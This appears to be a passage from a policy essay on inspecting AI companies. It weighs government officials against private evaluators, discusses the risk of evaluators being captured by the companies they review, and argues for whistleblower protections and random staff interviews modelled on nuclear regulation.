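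The main attraction is that nobody has to write all the rules in advance. If supervisors discover a new way around the filters in May, they can ask for a change in June. But companies may not know what supervisors will demand, and two supervisors may treat the same problem differently. Wills also acknowledges that officials might become too deferential, block useful products, or attract hackers who want the information they hold.

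Leicht wants private evaluators to work inside the companies on tasks that the government sets. They would investigate incidents, monitor the companies permanently and report directly to officials. Leicht argues that the government lacks the expertise to do this itself, and that several departments are fighting over who controls AI policy, so expertise built up in one could be wasted if another won. Private evaluators already know the companies' staff. They also keep the government at some distance from a private company's daily work, which matters to people who worry about political officials sitting in on its meetings.

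Leicht's plan would not require Congress to act first. The White House would tell the companies what access it expected and rely on their reluctance to risk the consequences of refusing. Leicht would prefer a law and calls the present way of governing by phone call objectionable, but doubts that a law will pass in time. The plan could start quickly, but it would leave inspection dependent on the wishes of whoever was in office. Calling OpenAI would also do nothing to secure access to a small virology company that the White House had never heard of.

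The biggest weakness of the arrangements so far is that evaluators depend on the companies' consent. A company can invite them when it expects good results, narrow their questions, or decline to invite a critical evaluator back. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the August investigation, but it still needs companies to give it access. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire, to its credit, reportedly turned OpenAI down, but a regulator would not normally let an inspector work at a company that had recently tried to buy the inspector's employer.

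Leicht expects evaluators to become tougher once the government requires their presence, because the company can no longer send them away. That is plausible, but the requirement would not remove capture through familiarity. Factory auditors reported fewer violations at sites they already knew. Charnock et al. suggest having the evaluators' colleagues from outside the company review the findings periodically. Someone in government would also have to check the evaluators, as Leicht admits, so the government needs some experts of its own in any case.

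For a licensed scientific AI operator, combining officials and private specialists seems better than using either alone. The specialists could do much of the technical work if the regulator chose them, paid them and decided what they examined. Officials should lead the inspections and decide on penalties, because an official who finds a filter switched off can suspend the licence, while a private evaluator can only write about it.

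### Will the staff talk?

Inspectors learn some of the most useful things from employees. A reviewer may mention that the team stopped reading low-level flags in August, which an inspector would need weeks to work out from the logs. But the reviewer will only say so if speaking up seems safe.

Section 50.7 of the NRC's regulations forbids nuclear licensees and their contractors to punish workers for raising safety concerns with their employer or the NRC. Punishment includes dismissal and worse pay or conditions. The NRC can fine the licensee or take away its licence, and the worker can seek reinstatement and back pay through the Department of Labor. Employers also can't use a severance agreement to stop someone from talking to the NRC. The rule does not protect workers from dismissal for other, legitimate reasons, so disputes are often about the employer's motive.

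In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation. OpenAI also states that employees have the right to report to government agencies, but METR is a private organisation, so that right does not obviously cover a conversation with one of its evaluators. A law that relied on private inspectors would need to protect employees who speak to them as fully as those who speak to officials.

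The November pilot added formal limits on these conversations. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

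The confirmation rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and casual remarks are poor evidence, but it still gives the company considerable control over what the public hears. The rule about approaching assessors is harder to defend, because someone with a serious worry about their manager is unlikely to raise it if the company must know about the conversation first. A government inspector should be able to talk to any employee or contractor in private, and the operator should have no right to know who said what.

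Legal protection won't make everyone candid. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places evaluators can't see. Financial regulators can require banks to keep business conversations on company systems, where supervisors can later read them, but employees can still talk in person. Leicht thinks a Slack channel would go quiet if government experts joined it, and that evaluators the staff already know would hear more.

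Stationing an inspector on site could help, since people get used to seeing the inspector and may mention small things before they become serious. But everyone nearby can see an employee walk into the inspector's office. Inspectors should therefore offer a phone line outside the company and routinely interview a random selection of staff, so that meeting an inspector doesn't suggest that someone has reported a problem. If 10 people in a company of 200 know about a problem, interviewing 40 at random gives about a 90% chance of reaching at least one of them.
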